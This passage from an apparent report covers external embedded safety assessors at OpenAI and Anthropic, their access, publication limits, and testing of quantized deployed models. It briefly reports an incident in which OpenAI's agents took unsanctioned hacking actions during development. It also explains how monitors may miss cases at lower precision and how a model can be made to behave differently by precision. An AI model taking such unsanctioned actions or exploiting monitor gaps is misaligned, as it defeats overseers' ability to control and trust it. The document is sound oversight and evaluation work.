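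In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors with narrower assignments. The table combines the terms from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | Access | Subject |
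|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | Samples from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Misaligned behavior that existing tests missed |
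| Goodfire | Model internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, and internal evaluations, for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

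Transluce's staff can look for omitted reasons, because their terms let them read raw reasoning and use some of their own tests. The terms do not specify whether the staff can make a model continue edited reasoning, inspect its activations or choose the precision of its weights. Goodfire is the assessor explicitly assigned to study model internals, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could allow every test in the access table, depending on which internal tools its staff can use.

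Access to early checkpoints also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hacking incident, in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions much earlier in development. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Auditors therefore need to check which agents a monitor covers as well as how accurately it reads their reasoning.

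Publication terms limit what the public can check. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's independent safety committee will receive the full report. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose the extent of the redactions, so readers know how much of the argument is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment for that part.

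### Testing the deployed version

If a company serves a quantized model, the auditor should test that version, because a good result at full precision is weak evidence about it. Rounding can change which experts run and which sparse autoencoder features survive, so a probe or feature monitor that works at full precision may miss more cases in the deployed model. Someone can also deliberately make a model behave differently at different precisions.

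To check for a difference, the auditor should compare rates across many runs rather than two individual texts, because even harmless rounding changes some tokens, which then changes the rest of the text. If an agent takes a harmful action in 2% of runs at full precision and 4% after quantization, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,140 runs of each version.

Besides the precision of the weights, the precision of the key-value cache and the number of requests that a server processes together also matter. An auditor who uses a public interface tests the real system but usually cannot see these settings or tell when they change. An auditor with a copy of the weights can see the settings but needs the company to confirm that the copy and its settings match the deployed system. If the company later changes the number format, the auditor can rerun the most important tests on the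 new version without repeating the whole search for influential factors.
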